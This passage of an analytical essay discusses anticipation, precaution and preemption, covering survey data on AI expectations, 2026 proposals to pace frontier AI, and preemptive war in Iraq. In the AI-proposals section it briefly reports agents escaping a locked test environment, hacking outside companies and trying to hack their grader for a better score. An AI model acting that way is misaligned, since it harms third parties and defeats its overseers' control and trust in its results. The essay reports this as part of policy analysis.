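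Later research applied the idea to computing. Mackenzie (2013), in *Programming subjects in the regime of anticipation*, examines how programmers in social media use machine learning, a semi-automated form of statistics that generates predictions from data. The programmers are agents of anticipation because they build systems that predict what other people will do. Mackenzie argues that they also internalise anticipation through their technical work. This usefully corrects the picture of experts who issue forecasts and a public that has to live with them, although Mackenzie claims only that changes in programming practice "hint at" what it is like to be such an agent.

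Kinsley's *Anticipating ubiquitous computing* similarly draws on geographers' debates about anticipation to examine research on computers built into people's everyday surroundings, a field that has been oriented towards visions of the future from the start.

### Who expects a Nobel-level discovery

If people who build a technology also come to believe in the future associated with it, they should expect more of it than everyone else does. Staff at the AI company Anthropic do expect more of AI than US adults in general. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked both groups largely the same questions in August 2026. One question listed eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled expert.

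| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 (US figure: workers only) | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 (US figure: workers only) | 5% | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (US figure: those who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |

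The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment across the economy. The groups disagreed mostly about how capable AI will become and how much time it will save.

Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, gives details that affect how to read the 39%. The 10,980 US adults came from an opt-in online panel, and half answered about 2030 while the other half answered about 2027. The researchers excluded "don't know" replies, which made up between 12% and 21% of answers, depending on the question. Counting them lowers the 39% to between 31% and 34%. In September the pollster put the same questions to another 7,613 adults, and the figure rose to 44%. The staff figure comes from an unweighted internal poll of 1,334 employees, who may differ from the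 colleagues who didn't reply. None of these details comes close to explaining the gap of 52 percentage points.

The gap suggests that different audiences will receive the same prediction very differently. A proposal that assumes Nobel-level AI by 2030 needs little defence in a group where nine in ten people expect it, but would need a great deal before a typical American audience. The gap doesn't show who is right. Anthropic's staff work with advanced models every day, which is a reason to take them seriously, but many of them have a professional and financial stake in the outcome, which is a reason for caution.

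We can learn much less from the survey about the regime that Adams, Murphy and Clarke describe. Its question about discoveries concerns what AI will be technically able to do, whether or not anybody uses it. A respondent can expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 without feeling any duty to act on it, and someone who finds the idea absurd may still spend evenings on an AI course because their boss insists. The percentages also don't show whether people look forward to the discovery, dread it or don't care.

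Other surveys do measure mood. In *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that an index of feeling about AI, based on more than 7,300 US adults, stood at 42 out of 100 in October, more negative than positive. But these were different people from Anthropic's respondents, so we can't tell whether those who expect the most from AI are the gloomiest or the most cheerful.

The closest evidence on fear and hope comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which an AI interviewer talked to users of the company's model Claude in 159 countries. The same person often felt both hope and alarm. An Israeli lawyer saved time by using AI to review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided. A few people also seemed to feel the sense of duty described in the 2009 essay. A Nigerian entrepreneur with no savings hoped that using AI more cleverly might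 offer a way out, and added, "It still depends on me."

That remark fits Adams, Murphy and Clarke's definition of optimisation almost exactly, but it comes from one person in a group of volunteers who already used the product. In November and December 2025, Anthropic also surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI, and it plans to repeat that survey regularly. A proper test of the theory would ask the same people what they expect from AI, how they feel about it and what they think they should do as a result.

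## Precaution: stopping a process before irreversible damage

Precaution, the logic of halting an identified danger in time, began as a legal principle in West Germany in the early 1970s. Anderson glosses the German term, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, as "taking care before acting". The principle allowed officials to limit pollution without first proving which polluter had damaged which trees. They needed it in the early 1980s, when foresters reported trees dying over large areas and scientists disagreed about why. In 1983, despite this disagreement, the government ordered large power stations to cut their sulphur emissions. The forests survived, and people still argue about whether the cuts saved them or the foresters had exaggerated the danger.

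Governments agreed on a weak form of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. It is weak because it doesn't oblige anyone to act, and costs still count.

The United Nations had adopted a much stronger wording ten years earlier in the World Charter for Nature. The charter puts the burden of proof on the people who propose a risky activity, who must show that the benefits outweigh the damage. Where they don't fully understand the possible harm, "the activities should not proceed", so uncertainty is itself a reason to stop.

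The European Union put the principle into the Maastricht Treaty, also in 1992, without defining it. In guidance published in 2000, the European Commission asked for measures in proportion to the danger, a comparison of the costs of acting and not acting, and a review whenever new evidence appears. Two years later, an EU court upheld a ban on feeding animals the antibiotic virginiamycin, which might have bred resistant bacteria, but ruled that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. The EU's approach is closer to Rio than to the Charter, although it also requires companies to get approval before they sell a genetically modified crop. Anderson mentions more than 14 definitions of the principle, so anyone who appeals to it needs to say which one they mean.

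### Ewald's demon and Anderson's two marks

In a 2002 essay, François Ewald places precaution in a history of how societies deal with misfortune. In the nineteenth century, people had to provide for their own bad luck. In the twentieth, governments and insurers spread the losses, because factory accidents happened at steady rates and money could at least partly compensate for them. Precaution is for damage that money can't compensate for, and for threats that are, in a phrase Anderson takes from Ewald, "apprehended without being assessed".

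Ewald compares the cautious official to René Descartes, who imagined a malicious demon that deceived him about everything, to find out which beliefs could survive such doubt. The official likewise has to take seriously harms that nobody has demonstrated, including the worst ones. But there is no natural limit to the harms an official can imagine, so any new product could be suspected of causing a catastrophe.

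Anderson's two marks of precaution require that somebody has identified a particular threat, even if the science is uncertain, and that the intervention comes before the damage becomes irreversible. Officials then have to keep comparing what the threat could become with the drawbacks of acting or waiting. The German sulphur rules had both marks. A general worry that some future technology might do something terrible doesn't qualify, because nobody has identified a particular threat.

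### Whose way of life a precaution protects

Anderson uses carbon offsets to show that precaution involves a choice about what to protect. Suppose an airline emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and pays for a wind farm in India that prevents the same amount of emissions by replacing coal power. On paper, the atmosphere is no worse off. Traders buy and sell such reductions as a commodity. The excess emissions usually occur in the richer North and the reductions in the poorer South. Offsetting meets both criteria for precaution because warming is an identified process and the aim is to slow it before it becomes irreversible.

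A government could have rationed flights as a precaution instead, but that would have ended cheap air travel, whereas the offset keeps planes flying and relies on people elsewhere to change. Anderson concludes that offsets save "a capitalist life of continual capital accumulation and growth". This goes a little far, because lower emissions also benefit a farmer on a flood plain who owns no shares. But the choice between rationing flights and paying for wind farms is political and can't be settled by climate science. Offsets also protect a way of life without working as a precaution if investors would have built the wind farm anyway, because the airline's 1,000 tonnes are then extra emissions.

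### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why irreversibility matters in its own right. Someone who makes a decision that can't be undone gives up the chance to learn more first, and that chance has value.

Suppose a company can deploy a new technology. If the technology is safe, society gains 10 a year for two years. If it is harmful, society loses 200 and can't recover it. If the company waits a year, society gives up the first year's gain, but researchers may find out in that time whether the technology is safe.

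| Chance of harm | Deploy now | Wait a year and learn the answer | Wait a year and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 (best never to deploy) |
| 7% | 0.93 × 20 − 0.07 × 200 = 4.6 | 0.93 × 10 = 9.3 | 0 (best never to deploy) |
| 1% | 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 200 = 17.8 | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9 |

At a 10% chance of harm, deploying now loses 2 on average, while waiting gains 9, because the company goes ahead only if the answer is good. At 1%, the danger is too small to justify giving up a year's benefits. At 7%, deploying now has a positive expected value, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it, but waiting is worth twice as much. The two options have equal expected value at a chance of about 4.8%.

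The case for waiting depends on the company learning something during the year. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble twelve months later with half the possible gain, so waiting is never better than deciding immediately whether to deploy or give up.

The case for waiting also depends on the loss being permanent. If the company could withdraw a harmful technology after losing only 10, deploying now at a 10% chance of harm would be worth 17, compared with 9 from waiting. Trying the technology would then be the best way to learn about it.

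Real tests are less reliable than the one in the table. Suppose researchers catch only half of harmful technologies and never reject a safe one. At a 10% chance of harm, deploying everything that passes has an expected value of 9 − 0.05 × 200 = −1, so passing the test isn't enough to justify deployment. Researchers would have to catch more than 55% of harmful technologies for waiting to be worthwhile.

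A year's delay can also do irreversible harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for slowing AI down, but he also tells of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known objection to strong precaution, which is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because precautions can cause serious harm too. A regulator who must stop anything that might cause serious harm has to block a new drug because it may have fatal side effects, but mustn't block it either, because patients it would have cured may die. Closing a nuclear plant removes one danger but may lead to more coal smoke. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, typically the new and vivid ones, and mind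 a loss more than a missed gain.

The objection doesn't apply to the Rio wording, which allows officials to weigh risks on both sides. But that wording gives them very little guidance on how to weigh them.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to give the principle a firmer form. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and restricts it to cases that meet four conditions: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have outcomes they can't accept, and the dangers they consider are realistic. The last condition rules out most of Ewald's demons. The new drug fails the first two conditions, since regulators have trial data and patients care a great deal about a cure, so maximin doesn't apply and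 can't cause paralysis.

These conditions are demanding, and people dispute nearly all of them in the case of advanced AI. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases cares very much about the gains. Someone who expects a hostile state to build it first doesn't think the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome. Gardiner's rule is still useful for identifying what these two people disagree about.

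The EU avoids paralysis by requiring precautionary measures to be proportionate, so a possible harm doesn't automatically block an activity. Officials can also choose measures they can reverse, such as a one-year moratorium, over risking harm they can't, such as the extinction of a species. Sunstein partly accepts this argument and supports a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic and irreversible harm. But temporary measures can last a long time. EU governments informally stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998 and didn't start again until 2004.

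### The AI proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic urged AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*.

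In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. In November Amodei proposed that the law require a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

| | Future invoked | Trigger | What the delay would reveal | Who is constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Automated AI development speeds up under intense competition | None yet | Nothing directly, since signatories want the tools for a delay | Nobody yet |
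| Amodei's waiting period | AI improves AI faster than people can understand or control it | A company trains a significantly more capable frontier model | Perhaps whether the new model is safe to use in research | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Someone builds superintelligence | A system is superintelligent or has a listed "precursor" trait | Nothing that the ban depends on | Developers of such systems, and of advanced AI during a pause |

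The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the request and would go further, stresses that the signatories were not asking for any change of pace now (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

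In the worked example's terms, the signatories want to be able to wait, but a company can't if its rivals will overtake it. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off slowing down together but each has a reason to carry on. State lawmakers thought the companies could address the problem themselves. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

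Amodei's September essay comes closer to Anderson's first mark, because it begins with real events. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That window runs from March to September 2027, so people will be able to check his forecast. The second mark is harder to find, because even a loss of that size might be recoverable, and nobody knows at what point AI that improves AI would escape human control for good.

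Amodei also argues that a delay would be useful now, though it would have made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is the right kind of argument for a delay because it concerns what people would learn, and the November proposals should be judged by the same standard.

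### How much time a waiting period buys

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules for pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the pacing rules would set capability thresholds, and the government could block the training or deployment of a model whose safety hadn't kept up.

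Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, during which its staff can use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference from the recommended 60 to 90 days to commercial pressure. Amodei says that the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

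Neither version comes close to the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waiting periods into the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a full year would require a wait of nearly six months for each AI model.

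Those figures are rough because they come from a model that its developers revise every few months. The mechanism is more convincing, and it implies that waiting 60 days for each new model would slow researchers down much more if each were far better than the last.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI development should stop rather than slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that you can't see your own hand. He first took Amodei to be proposing a speed of about 50, but now thinks the proposal is closer to 85. Slowing down makes the driver safer only if they can see the edge in time to brake. Häggström's driver can't, so this is a case in which we learn nothing by waiting. Amodei believes that researchers can already see some way ahead.

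There is some evidence of what companies can do with extra time. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and reports that this helped its staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That work is useful, but we can't tell from the count how serious the issues were, how many remain, or what share of dangerous models the company's testers would catch. In the example above, the value of waiting depended on that share.

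A ban doesn't rely on any of this. According to a November 2026 article in the magazine *Reason*, the Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is the closest of the three proposals to strong precaution, and its effects depend heavily on which traits it lists. *Reason* argues that the ban would criminalise AI that people use today. If so, the bill would impose large, certain losses to prevent an uncertain one. But a shorter list might miss a dangerous system. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, for the next Congress. *Newsweek* reported that Sanders repeated the call for a pause and a ban in a December speech, in which he called AI a "national emergency".

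OpenAI's leaders have also moved towards the strong version. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the World Charter for Nature does.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb, but that would crush the many small, customised models businesses use. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they wanted to, and to stop seeking an exemption from antitrust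 law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rely on product liability and market pressure. He doubts the danger itself, and told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

The point about fixed costs is sound in general but fits this plan poorly, because the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would be stronger if Congress extended the rules beyond those companies. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. Unlike the audits, the waiting period first affects whichever company has just trained the best model, and gives the others time to catch up. It would be odd for a market leader to ask for this if it only wanted to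 protect its lead.

Liability is a weaker substitute than Sacks suggests. It works when a court can identify the company responsible and the company can pay. Few companies could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no payment reverses a permanent loss of control. Ewald separated precaution from insurance for that reason. Liability can still deter smaller harms, and a country can have both liability and precaution. Constantin points out that from 9 December 2026 the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability.

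Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better version of the complaint. Karpf agrees that AI needs regulation and that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote. Even if the concern is sincere, this commercial interest is a reason not to let the industry set its own pace. Amodei now wants the rules in law, which partly answers Karpf. Legislators would still need advice from people who don't work for the companies, because the companies hold so much of the evidence.

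### Would delay help rivals?

Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This argument is stronger for longer delays. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a 60-day wait sets development back about four months, as Gould and Bostock estimate, the United States would keep a lead of two to eight months even if China didn't slow down. A delay of a year or two would eliminate that lead.

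The argument also depends on which danger is feared. Winning the AI race matters a great deal if the danger is misuse by a hostile government, but much less if nobody will be able to control the system, a risk that also gives China its own reasons to slow down. In his September plan, Amodei proposed trying to coordinate with China alongside export controls, but warned that compliance would be hard to verify.

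Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project takes the opposing view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

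Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That assumption makes a wait of a few months look sufficient. Lifland's plan is also a gamble, because a pause might persuade China to negotiate or might let it catch up, and there has been no earlier AI pause to judge by.

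## Preemption: acting before a threat has formed

Preemption starts earlier than precaution. Officials act when they only suspect that a danger may form, and they try to change the conditions it could come from. If a hostile country has a germ laboratory, for example, a neighboring government might respond in several ways.

| Approach | What the government knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | The laboratory is badly run and a germ could escape | Stops selling it dangerous strains |
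| Deterrence | The neighbour has a germ weapon | Promises to retaliate if the neighbour uses it |
| Self-defence | The neighbour's army is loading the weapon onto missiles | Destroys the missiles |
| Preemption | The neighbour might want such a weapon one day | Overthrows the neighbour's rulers |

Many international lawyers use the words differently, calling an attack preemptive if it forestalls an imminent attack and preventive if it targets a more distant threat. Their classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". *A more secure world* (2004), a report by a United Nations expert panel, sets a slightly looser test. It accepts that a state may strike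 first if an attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the force is proportionate. It calls on governments to take their evidence about more distant threats to the Security Council.

A few governments and scholars would also allow an attack in the "last window of opportunity", when waiting longer would make defence impossible. They argue that an enemy with a nuclear or biological weapon may give no visible warning. Israel's strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 revived the dispute. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), the military lawyer Terry Gill objects that this reading would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war, and points out that negotiations with Iran were still under way. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends the strikes as a lawful response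 to an imminent attack. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counts at most four states that have explicitly called the test lawful and 120 that have explicitly rejected it.

### Massumi's affective fact

Massumi thinks preemption helps to produce the thing it is aimed at. *The Future Birth of the Affective Fact* describes how the authorities closed Montreal's airport in May 2005 after someone found white powder there. People in decontamination suits arrived, flights from other cities were held up and television stations covered it live. Fear of an attack caused the disruption that people had feared an attack would bring. A day later the powder turned out to be flour, but news reports went on calling the incident a "toxic substance alert".

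Massumi calls this an affective fact. People had felt a danger, so the response seemed justified whatever the powder was. He applied the same reasoning to Iraq in a 2011 talk, transcribed on the blog Aphelis, arguing that President George W. Bush felt certain Saddam Hussein "would have if he could have". Nobody can disprove a potential, because even if nothing happens for years, something still might.

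This argument treats two claims as one, though they need different evidence. Fear of an attack can have some of an attack's effects, but those effects are usually much smaller, since closing an airport is expensive and disruptive but doesn't kill people as a cloud of anthrax does. Massumi also asserts, without citing anyone who was there, that nobody at the airport was annoyed and that the response restored confidence.

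The evidence is mixed for the bolder claim that preemption creates real weapons and enemies. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and much more determined weapons programme. But Israel also bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another.

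### Working inside the process

*Pre-empting Emergence* (Cooper, 2006) uses microbiology to explain how people can act on a threat that doesn't exist yet. In the 1950s, the microbiologist René Dubos argued that people and microbes evolve together, so new diseases would keep emerging unpredictably and medicine would never defeat disease for good. Although a health service can't stop a germ that nobody can identify yet, researchers can take part in the process that produces new germs and try to get ahead of it.

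Cooper's example is DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, whose scientists used DNA shuffling, a way of rapidly recombining whole stretches of genomes, to look for antibiotics and vaccines against diseases that had not yet appeared. DARPA did more risky genetic engineering, and did it faster, where a cautious government might have suspended it. Cooper sees the same pattern in a 2003 Pentagon report that suggested releasing gases into the atmosphere to counteract climate change.

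Defensive research can end up supplying an attacker. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and in 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies review found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attack came from within a programme meant to prevent such attacks. But the army had been working on anthrax vaccines for decades before preemption became a declared doctrine, and one theft is not enough to show whether such research makes people less safe overall.

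Cooper is less fair to precaution, which she describes as "absolute intolerance to the future". That description fits the strictest versions but not the Rio Declaration, which lets governments weigh costs and proceed.

### The 2002 strategy

The Bush administration made preemption official policy in its *National Security Strategy* of September 2002. It accepted that deterrence had worked against the Soviet Union, a cautious opponent with much to lose, but doubted that it would work against terrorists who sought martyrdom or rulers willing to gamble with their people's lives. Lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of armies before they accepted a first strike. The administration wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to weapons that an enemy could hide and use without warning. In the covering letter, Bush promised to act against emerging threats "before they are fully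 formed".

Cooper reads this as a new kind of law that bases the right to use violence on shared apprehension about the future. Parts of the strategy support this reading, such as the argument for acting "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of an attack. But on the same pages, the strategy promises better intelligence and close coordination with allies, limits the aim to removing "a specific threat", and warns other nations against using preemption as a pretext for aggression.

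Brookings' *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* points out that the United States had used preventive force before it adopted the doctrine, and that the formal announcement was new. According to Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, the announcement led other countries to resent a right that Washington claimed for itself but not for them, which might make them less willing to help against terrorism.

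### What inspectors found in Iraq

The case for invading Iraq mixed claims about the present with claims about the future. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. Inspectors could check whether the weapons existed, but not whether Saddam would use them or give them to terrorists.

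United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found some violations, including missiles that exceeded the range Iraq was allowed, and began destroying the missiles. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said the remaining work would take months. The invasion began on 20 March.

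The inspections should have made officials less sure that Iraq had stockpiles, by an amount that depended on how much they trusted the inspectors. Suppose an official was 80% sure that the stockpiles existed, and thought inspectors had a 90% chance of finding them if they did. After a search that found nothing, the official should have been only 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.20), or about 29%, sure. An official who started equally sure but gave the inspectors a 50% chance of success should still have been about 67% sure. American officials had some reason to doubt the inspectors, because Iraq had deceived earlier teams in the 1990s. But either official would have learned more from further inspections, and nothing suggested that an attack was coming that spring.

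After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country without obstruction from Saddam's government. Its final report, in September 2004, found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, although Saddam hoped to rebuild once sanctions were lifted. Troops did find chemical shells from before 1991, mostly corroded.

The justification for the war survived because Bush shifted it from weapons to intentions. In December 2003 the journalist Diane Sawyer asked him about the difference between having weapons and possibly acquiring them, and he replied, "So what's the difference?" When the Survey Group reported, he said the war had been right because Saddam had kept the knowledge and the intent to make such weapons and could have passed that knowledge to terrorists. Bush had replaced a claim that inspectors could test with an untestable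 one, which closely matches Massumi's account.

Some of the public also kept believing in the weapons. In Harris polls, the share of American adults who thought Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the war began rose from 36% in February 2005 to 50% in July 2006, long after the Survey Group's report. That looks like an affective fact, but another possible explanation is that many people took the discovery of old shells as proof. Two Republican politicians had announced the discovery of about 500 of the shells a month before the second poll.

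### The one per cent doctrine

In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a November 2001 briefing about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance they were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

Suppose the bomb would cause a loss of 1,000. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is 10, so it is worth spending up to 10 to remove the danger. If officials treat the 1% as a certainty, they will spend up to 1,000, a hundred times as much. The mistake is easy to miss in a single case, because nobody finds out what would have happened if officials had not acted, but it is clearer when they face a hundred suspected programmes and only one is real.

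| Policy | Spending | Loss from the real programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Act on all 100, at 10 each | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Act on all 100, at 50 each | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Inspect all 100, at 1 each, then act on the real one, at 50 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

Acting on every suspicion means being wrong 99 times out of 100. At 50 each, the government spends 5,000 to avoid a loss of 1,000, although each action looks worthwhile to someone who is sure the programme is real. Inspection is far cheaper. Its expected total cost is 150, or 245 if inspectors miss the real programme one time in ten.

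Cheney's defenders can answer that 1,000 is far too low a figure for the loss from a nuclear explosion in a city. If the loss is 100,000, spending 1,000 to remove a 1% chance of it is reasonable. That is a sound argument for taking small chances of disaster seriously, but it still relies on multiplying the loss by 1%. The same reasoning applies to the response, since an invasion may have its own 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. An official who treats one small chance as certain and ignores the other is being inconsistent. In the case that prompted Cheney's remark, the response was fairly modest. Pakistan detained the scientists, and the CIA's director flew to Islamabad to press for further action.

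### Other explanations for the war

There is good evidence for error, deception and strategy as explanations of the invasion of Iraq, although Massumi calls it "facile" to accuse the Bush administration of factual deception. In 2005 an official commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons. They had relied heavily on an informant code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing his story about mobile germ laboratories. In 2008 a Senate committee found that officials had claimed a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda that the intelligence didn't support. Congress had made removing Saddam declared American policy in 1998, when it passed the Iraq Liberation Act, so some officials had wanted him gone well before they feared another attack like that of 11 September.

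Some of Massumi's own evidence supports the same conclusion. He cites the journalist Bob Woodward's reports of signs that Bush had decided on war as early as November 2001, and a leaked British memo from July 2002 that described the facts as being fixed around the policy. If leaders chose the war first and looked for reasons afterwards, the affective fact is a better explanation of why so many people accepted the decision than of why leaders made it.

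Massumi is more convincing about the consequences. The invasion created terrorists while failing to turn up the missing weapons. Al-Qaeda in Iraq grew out of the insurgency and later gave rise to the Islamic State. Anderson goes further, arguing that preemption is indifferent to such effects because they create new opportunities, such as contracts for private security firms. Companies certainly made money in Iraq, but it is hard to call the United States indifferent to the insurgency when it fought it for years and lost thousands of soldiers.

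Acting early sometimes stops real attacks. In August 2006 British police arrested about two dozen people over a plan to blow up transatlantic airliners with explosives disguised as soft drinks. Police had recovered bomb-making materials and videos in which the plotters prepared for death. But acting before anyone had bought a ticket made the case harder to prove. The first jury couldn't agree on whether the targets were aircraft, and in 2009 a second jury convicted three men of plotting to blow up airliners.

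This plot had already taken shape, so stopping it was ordinary police work. Canada's arrest of Mohamed Hersi in 2011 comes closer to preemption. According to Stockdale, police stopped Hersi at Toronto's airport because they believed he was going to join the Somali militant group Al-Shabaab, but admitted that their investigation had not shown him to be a direct threat to Canadians. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Stockdale finds the case troubling but concedes that the law has long allowed arrests for preparing a serious crime.

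A trial at least forces the government to show its evidence. American no-fly lists involve much less scrutiny. In 2015 US officials told a court that the lists relied on "predictive judgments", and a former CIA analyst testified that there was no sign the government had ever checked how accurate those judgments were. It could have done so, for instance, by following what happened to people officials had considered listing but left off.

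In *Preemption Today*, Massumi (2025) now finds the same logic in drone warfare, Chinese policing of future crimes, conspiracy theories and machine learning. Some of these are good candidates, but a drone strike and a conspiracy theory share little beyond suspicion about the future, and a theory that covers both can't tell us much about when preemption works.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most ambitious case for policing threats that nobody has yet identified. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Nobody knew in advance that this would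 be physically impossible.

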